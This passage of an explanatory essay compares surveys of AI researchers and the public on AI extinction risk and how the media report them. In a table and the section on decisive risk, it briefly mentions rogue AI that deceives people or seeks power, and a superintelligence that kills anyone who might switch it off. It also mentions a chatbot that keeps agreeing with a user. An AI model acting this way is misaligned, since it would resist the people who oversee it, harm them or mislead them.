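Most respondents gave no such detail, and Karanam warns that "misuse" can become a catch-all when nobody specifies who is misusing AI or how. The team published 50 categories of answers, including one for lack of public participation that only 0.1 percent of answers mentioned, but none for weapons. Probably not many respondents wrote about weapons, although the team may have filed such answers under malicious use.

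Researchers take deadly misuse seriously when a survey describes it. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, far more of them were seriously concerned about the scenario involving engineered viruses than about the one in which AI causes a disaster. So some of those who wrote "misuse" may well have had mass killing in mind.

Careful definitions don't fully separate misuse from other dangers. In the Delphi study, "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both categories.

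### Four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists malicious use and rogue AI among four sources of catastrophic risk. The table gives the four sources and adds UCL categories that could belong with each.

| Source | How the catastrophe starts | Examples | Possible UCL categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone intends harm | Engineered pandemics, propaganda, permanent dictatorship | Malicious use, misuse, misinformation, power concentration |
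| AI race | Competition pushes countries or companies to use unsafe AI | Automated warfare, mass unemployment, dependence on AI | Jobs, speed, geopolitics |
| Organisational risks | An organisation that builds or uses AI has an accident | Leak or theft of a dangerous system | Responsibility, security |
| Rogue AI | People can't control a system more intelligent than they are | A system that deceives people or seeks power | Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI |

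The three most common worries in the UCL survey could all fall under malicious use in Hendrycks and colleagues' list of AI dangers, and the fourth, job loss, could fall under the AI race. But Hendrycks and colleagues set out to describe how each danger could become catastrophic. Their list shows that misinformation has a catastrophic version, but we can't tell from it how many people have that version in mind when they name misinformation as a worry.

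The most direct route from misuse to extinction is an engineered pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and technology to create new pathogens, and argue that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over. It might take only one of them to cause a disaster, and the motive already exists. In 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, released poison on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. With better weapons, they might have killed many more.

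Misinformation and job loss are less directly linked to extinction than misuse is. False information could stop people from agreeing on basic facts and weaken democracy until a government or company takes power permanently. Rapid automation could make people so dependent on AI that they lose control of their own affairs. Humanity would survive in both cases, so these outcomes are closer to the permanent disempowerment in the AI Impacts question than to extinction.

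Misuse would remain a danger even if researchers solved the alignment problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a person or group who controlled an obedient AGI could use it to dominate the world. A researcher who considers rogue AI a fantasy could therefore give a high probability on the extinction question because of misuse, and also name misuse as the main worry.

But the AI Impacts results suggest that misuse isn't the main source of the high odds. In 2023, the probabilities were higher when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, which leaves out most misuse. If misuse were the main source, they should have been lower. This evidence is only moderately strong, because each respondent saw only one version of the question and may not have noticed how narrow it was. Some may also have counted a failure to keep AI away from terrorists as an inability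 to control it.

### What AI leaders fear in private

In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that its journalists privately ask almost every AI leader which AI risk worries them most, which is nearly the same question UCL asked. Almost all the leaders named a killer pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly for anyone to stop. They fear that AI will help someone create it, so a leader who answered UCL in one word might have written "misuse".

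These were informal conversations, and Axios doesn't report how many people it asked. The heads of AI companies are far from typical researchers, and several had recently signed an open letter about AI-derived biological weapons, so the subject was fresh in their minds. They might also find it easier to admit fearing a terrorist's virus, or another kind of misuse, than a system that escapes their control. Still, the answers show that some people who name misuse as their greatest worry mean something that could kill millions.

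A killer pathogen doesn't have to cause extinction, though. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the Black Death killed 200 million people, equivalent to four billion today, and humanity survived. Someone could give a 10 percent chance to an engineered pandemic that kills millions and far less than 1 percent to one that kills everyone. The national security practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology similarly gave mass deaths higher odds than extinction. Axios writes that the pathogen "isn't a likely scenario", only a plausible one.

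### Sudden catastrophe or gradual collapse

Misinformation and job loss could also contribute to a catastrophe that nobody intends. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the standard example, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources and kills anyone who might switch it off.

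In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage. An imagined version set in 2040 shows how misinformation could play a part:

1. Faked videos and personalised propaganda become so common that reasoned public debate is almost impossible.
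2. People can no longer tell real documents from fakes, so they stop trusting official sources. Messages that imitate friends and relatives damage trust in private life too.
3. Other harms weaken society at the same time. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has made citizens afraid to speak freely.
4. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out.
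5. Governments try to restore order, but people act on the false stories they already believe. Each government is also busy with its own emergency, so countries can't organise a joint response.
6. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

In this story, an attack causes the blackout, and misinformation leaves institutions unable to deal with it because people no longer believe what those institutions tell them. A society with more trust might survive the same attack.

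Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a similar danger, in which disinformation, weapons and unemployment do more damage together than they would separately. This scenario doesn't require a rogue superintelligence, because Bales assumes that no AI system with unlimited ambitions will appear in the coming decades. Bales claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to investigate, and notes that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far.

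A path with this many steps is much less likely than any single step. If each of the last five steps had an even chance of following the one before, the first would lead to the last only about 3 percent of the time. An even chance seems too high for the step from riots to the permanent collapse of civilisation. But there may be many other paths, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

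Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic only partly supports this argument. It disrupted economies everywhere, but most institutions kept working, which shows that societies can also recover from a global crisis.

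### If every harm counts as extinction risk

It is possible to imagine a way for almost any worry in the UCL survey to lead to extinction. Loss of skills could leave people unable to take over when AI systems fail, and hype could persuade governments to rely on systems that don't work. But if all these worries counted as worries about extinction, nearly every respondent would have one, and the term would no longer distinguish someone who fears the end of humanity from the respondent who wrote, "I may become lazy". Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications.

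People already use the terms loosely. Swoboda and colleagues observe that "existential risks" and "catastrophic risks" often refer to the same dangers. "Accumulative" has also acquired a second meaning. Kasirzadeh uses it for a kind of existential risk, but Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use it for harms that build up through everyday use, such as when a chatbot keeps agreeing with a user that other people can't be trusted. They contrast these harms with existential threats. They add that the two can overlap, because accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe, but they don't claim that the two are equally severe.

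*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field shouldn't draw a sharp boundary between existential harms and lesser ones. This may be good advice for organising research, since work on one can help with the other. But even without a sharp boundary, someone who worries about lesser harms isn't necessarily worried about extinction.

Misinformation might be better described as a "risk factor" for extinction, as high blood pressure is for strokes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how today's AI could increase existential risks that come from other sources. An expert who worries about misinformation may therefore fear that it makes extinction more likely, or may be concerned only about its other harms.

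The same test can be applied to AI by asking whether a respondent would still worry if they knew humanity was certain to survive. One UCL respondent feared mass unemployment from which "there may be no way out", and another was concerned about sensitive information in training data. Both would presumably still worry. Mass unemployment and privacy violations have also happened many times without bringing civilisation close to permanent collapse.

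In the Delphi study, experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even with practical precautions. This is not an estimate of extinction risk, because financial losses alone could count as catastrophic in the study, and unemployment could cause those without killing anyone.

### How much of the gap the overlap could remove

Few UCL respondents explained what they meant by misuse, so we can only put limits on the overlap. At most 12.0 percent named a worry about advanced AI, and at most 20.5 percent mentioned malicious use or misuse. The table shows how the total would change if some of the second group meant mass killing.

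| Share of malicious use and misuse answers that meant mass killing | Respondents worried about advanced AI or mass killing, at most |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| One in ten | 14% |
| A quarter | 17% |
| Half | 22% |
| All | 32.5% |

In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51 percent gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. The UCL total would be more than 18 percentage points lower even if every answer about malicious use or misuse had meant mass killing. Probably far fewer did, since so few respondents gave details and the team found no need for a weapons category. A reasonable guess is that between a tenth and a quarter of those answers did, which would add only two to five points to the total.

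Probably very few of the answers about misinformation, jobs and privacy were about a path to catastrophe. None of the published examples for those categories describes one. Among the examples for other everyday harms, only one clearly does, from a respondent in the environment category who feared that AI's carbon footprint would worsen global warming "to the point society fails". The team didn't choose its examples at random, so they can't show how common such answers were.

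A researcher who wrote "misuse" and meant an engineered pandemic that could end humanity was naming an extinction risk, so there is nothing puzzling about that answer. But this overlap doesn't explain why a researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance would worry most that fake videos will influence how people vote.

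## How should the two findings be reported to the public?

Most people will learn about these surveys from a headline, and shortening either result can easily change its meaning. "The typical researcher gives extinction a 5 percent chance" can become "5 percent of researchers expect extinction", and "Three percent name existential risk as their main worry" can become "only 3 percent are worried about it".

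### When a probability becomes a share of people

The 5 percent in the 2023 AI Impacts survey is the chance that the median respondent gave to extinction or disempowerment, not the share of researchers who expect it. Reporting it as a share wrongly suggests that one researcher in twenty thinks humanity is doomed and that the other nineteen see nothing to fear.

Survey teams can make this mistake too, as the Institute for Security and Technology did on its web page with its practitioners' 33 percent.

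According to Scientific American, the headlines of January 2024 were variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance AI could wipe out humanity. The number is right, but the wording implies that the researchers agreed on it. The magazine's own wording, that half of the respondents gave 5 percent or more, is better. However, its headline, "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", states as fact an objection that some researchers raised, while the line below it suggests only that the survey "may have been biased".

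### When a main worry becomes the only one

The 3 percent in the UCL survey is the share who mentioned existential risk when asked for one worry, not the share who worry about it at all. Karanam, of the UCL team, correctly writes that 3 percent of researchers "said they were most worried" about existential risk. But the article's title asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI and answers, "Our survey suggests not". This is misleading because researchers who are most worried about something else may also be concerned about existential risk.

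Researchers can be concerned about a harm without mentioning it in their answers. Most of them selected misinformation when the survey offered a list of harms, even though 91 percent didn't mention it when answering without a list.

The article is more careful than its title. Karanam points out that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. But its conclusion describes "nearly 4,000 voices saying something else entirely", a count that includes the roughly 126 people who named existential risk.

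A poll of American voters led to a similar headline, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Of these, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 6 percent listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters surveyed thought extinction likely but did not list AI. But a voter whose top two issues are the cost of living and healthcare may still care a good deal about extinction.

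Unlike the two surveys of AI researchers, this poll collected both answers from the same people. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues. The figures also imply that about a third of those who did list AI thought extinction likely, not much more than the 27 percent among all voters. Rounding makes that fraction very rough, but most voters who listed AI apparently did so for reasons other than extinction.

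### The claim that extinction distracts

Some critics think that newspapers and politicians should talk less about extinction, however accurately they report it, because the subject draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. The journal Nature argued this in a 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and told Scientific American that people were using vague ideas about extinction as a "smokescreen".

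Members of the UK House of Lords have argued that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. One of its authors also objects to who sets the agenda, accusing wealthy people in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks are serious but want the debate to concentrate on who is accountable for AI, rather than on AGI.

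In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price responds to the Nature editorial. He asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. He also argues that the editorial overlooks a basic point about managing risk, which is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention.

Price's argument is about what people should pay attention to, but whether one subject actually draws attention away from the other is a question of cause and effect. One version of the claim is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract from current harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both steps. They suggest that ChatGPT may have caused the investment, and that the faster development then made more people worry about extinction. But they accept that technology executives who resist regulation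 while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms.

### Testing the claim with headlines

The best direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

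Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. For consistency, the team had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential risk differed from those of the control group. The team tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so some differences will look convincing by chance. The adjusted p-values allow for this, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

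| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
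| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted readers, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Only one did, the rating of the harm's impact in the second experiment, and that drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Based on that experiment's figures, the true effect was probably between a drop of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the second experiment's is unlikely, at least among Americans.

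This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people dismiss immediate harms. It is weaker evidence about months of news coverage, because participants read five short texts and answered straight afterwards. They could also give everything a high rating. Research during the COVID-19 pandemic suggested that a new danger may take attention away from an old one without reducing worry about it, and these ratings wouldn't detect that. In the first two experiments, participants also ranked the outcomes, which would be a better test, but the article's conclusion is based on the ratings.

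The ratings also don't measure worry, because participants rated capability, likelihood and impact. They thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and rated the impact of the two about equally, but a person may well fear the less likely harm more. The ratings therefore don't establish Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that people are much more concerned about immediate risks, or the claim in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release on the study, that "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival".

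The strongest form of the distraction claim is about institutions, which the experiments didn't study. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings and a research funder has a limited budget, so one subject can displace another even if the public worries about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, also concludes that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

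No other team appears to have published a direct replication. In the closest later work, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on the public. They found that concern rose when messages were about harms close to people's lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and they argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action. If they are right, stories about extinction may crowd out other subjects less than critics fear. Most of the team worked for groups that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, so they had a practical interest in finding messages that work.

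### The claim of false reassurance

The opposite complaint is that calling near-term worries the experts' "real" concerns falsely reassures people about extinction. This complaint has some basis in Karanam's article, which ends with a call for attention to "the real concerns of the people building it". A reader could easily conclude that those who know AI best think extinction very unlikely. The UCL survey can't support that conclusion, because the team never asked how likely extinction is. Karanam also writes that the value of the answers did not lie in their "predictive power".

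The phrase "the people building it" is also misleading, since most of UCL's respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Two people who had built advanced AI gave a very different account in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but "express fear privately", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

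These statements are two people's impressions of their colleagues, mainly at two companies. Nobody can check what others told them in private, so the statements don't reveal experts' "real" views either. AI leaders who spoke privately to Axios that summer mostly named a form of misuse, an engineered pathogen, as their greatest worry.

Nobody seems to have tested whether such articles reassure readers. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read only about immediate harms, so the public data could show whether those headlines lowered people's estimates of existential risk. That would be only a partial test, because the title of Karanam's article says that experts aren't worried about extinction, and a headline about deepfakes doesn't.

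### One researcher's 10 percent

A number can lose much of its information within a few days, as happened in September 2026. On 8 September, Coxon announced on the social network X that he was resigning. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. According to International Business Times, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

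Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", he wrote, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. In a follow-up post, he described the risk from current models as low. He worried instead about a future superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

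The Los Angeles Times correctly reported the figure in the body of its article as Hubinger's own estimate for the next decade. The summary at the top instead attributes it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the period to "this decade", which ends around 2030 rather than in 2036. If the risk were spread evenly over time, the shorter period alone would more than double the danger in each year.

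Other outlets were more careful. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, an explainer from the Wall Street Journal, named Hubinger and gave the right time period. EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning* explained that the figure was his personal estimate and not a prediction by Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from its models as low, though it was "less confident" of this than before.

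A headline can change the event an expert warned about, as well as its probability. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a long-established AI safety researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Losing control of AI would be a disaster, but people could survive it, so his words don't quite match the headline.

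A reader who saw only "more than 10 percent" couldn't tell whether Hubinger meant 11 percent or 60, or whether he had assumed that governments would take new precautions. The reader also wouldn't learn how much other well-known people disagree. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, a leading sceptic, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one. Geoffrey Hinton gives 10 to 20 percent, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

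Hubinger's bare figure also isn't directly comparable to the 10 percent median in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, though the two look the same in a headline. Hubinger's estimate is for literal extinction within ten years, while the survey question has no time limit and includes permanent disempowerment. If the typical researcher's 10 percent were spread evenly over a century, about 1 percent would fall within the next ten years, so Hubinger's estimate is probably many times higher than the typical researcher's for the same period.

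### What the public thought afterwards

Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 American adults, conducted for Politico between 13 and 15 September. Seventeen percent considered it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Landymore (2026) reported the same poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. There is a majority only if we count the people who saw a moderate risk, and seeing a moderate risk is very different from being terrified.

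The two articles also word the most extreme answer differently. Blaze Media reports that 17 percent believe AI "will almost certainly" destroy humanity, while Landymore writes that they are "almost certain" it "could". The second claim is much weaker, since a person can be certain that a plane could crash without thinking it will.

Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When the same people had to choose between two dangers, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger majority worried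 that people would use it to harm others.

The public's answers therefore resemble the experts', with widespread concern about survival and greater concern about misuse. They are also some evidence against the distraction claim, because misuse still came first in the results Quinnipiac published three weeks after Coxon's warning had reached tens of millions of people.

The polls can't show how much the warnings changed people's minds, because no pollster asked its main question about human survival just before 8 September. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March, about whether AI will do more harm or good in people's daily lives, and the answers had hardly changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose among liberals from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, but stayed almost level among conservatives, at 45 and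 then 44 percent. So much happened in those three years that no single event can explain the rise. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who think so at 64 percent, but a person could hold that view because of jobs alone.

### What a report should include

The mistakes above suggest what readers need in order to understand a result about AI risk:

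1. The question, including what it counts as a catastrophe and how many worries it asks for.
2. Whether the percentage is a probability or a share of respondents.
3. The time horizon, or the fact that the question had none.
4. The sample. "Authors at leading AI conferences" is more informative than "experts", and a single researcher's estimate should carry that researcher's name.
5. The spread. A median of 10 percent looks like agreement until readers learn how widely the answers varied.
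6. The response rate, which was low in both surveys.
7. The date of the answers. AI Impacts published its 2024 results in September 2026, so readers could easily mistake them for a reaction to that summer's incidents.

Reporters should also avoid writing "a 10 percent chance that AI could kill everyone". Taken literally, this is the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, and readers can't tell whether that meaning is intended. "A 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone" is clearer, and the 10 percent already expresses the doubt.

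Above all, nobody should infer how likely people think a risk is from how much they worry about it, or the reverse. In The Argument's poll, nearly all the voters who considered extinction likely named other issues as their priorities. YouGov had earlier asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and the causes ranked somewhat differently by likelihood than by concern. Anyone who has only one of the two answers should tell readers that the other question wasn't in the survey, or that it was in a different one.

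A headline can't hold all seven items. It has room to identify who answered and what they answered, and the first paragraph can supply the rest. The title of Karanam's article, for example, could become:

> Malicious use is AI researchers' most common main worry, at 11%; 3% name existential risk

The article could then begin like this:

> In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers around the world what one thing worried them most about AI. About 4 percent of those invited answered. Of those 3,718 respondents, 11 percent mentioned malicious use and 3 percent existential risk. The team didn't ask them how likely they thought a catastrophe was. AI Impacts asked a different group of researchers that question in December 2024, and about one in ten of those invited replied. The median answer was a 10 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment,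 with no time limit. About a quarter of respondents gave 1 percent or less, and about a quarter gave 25 percent or more.

The new headline leaves out the word "only", which Karanam put before the 3 percent. Readers can compare the 3 percent with the 11 percent for the most common worry and judge for themselves how small it is. The headline still has a weakness, because UCL's category for existential risk doesn't include every fear about advanced AI. A reporter with room for one more sentence should add that up to 12 percent of the answers expressed a fear about advanced AI.
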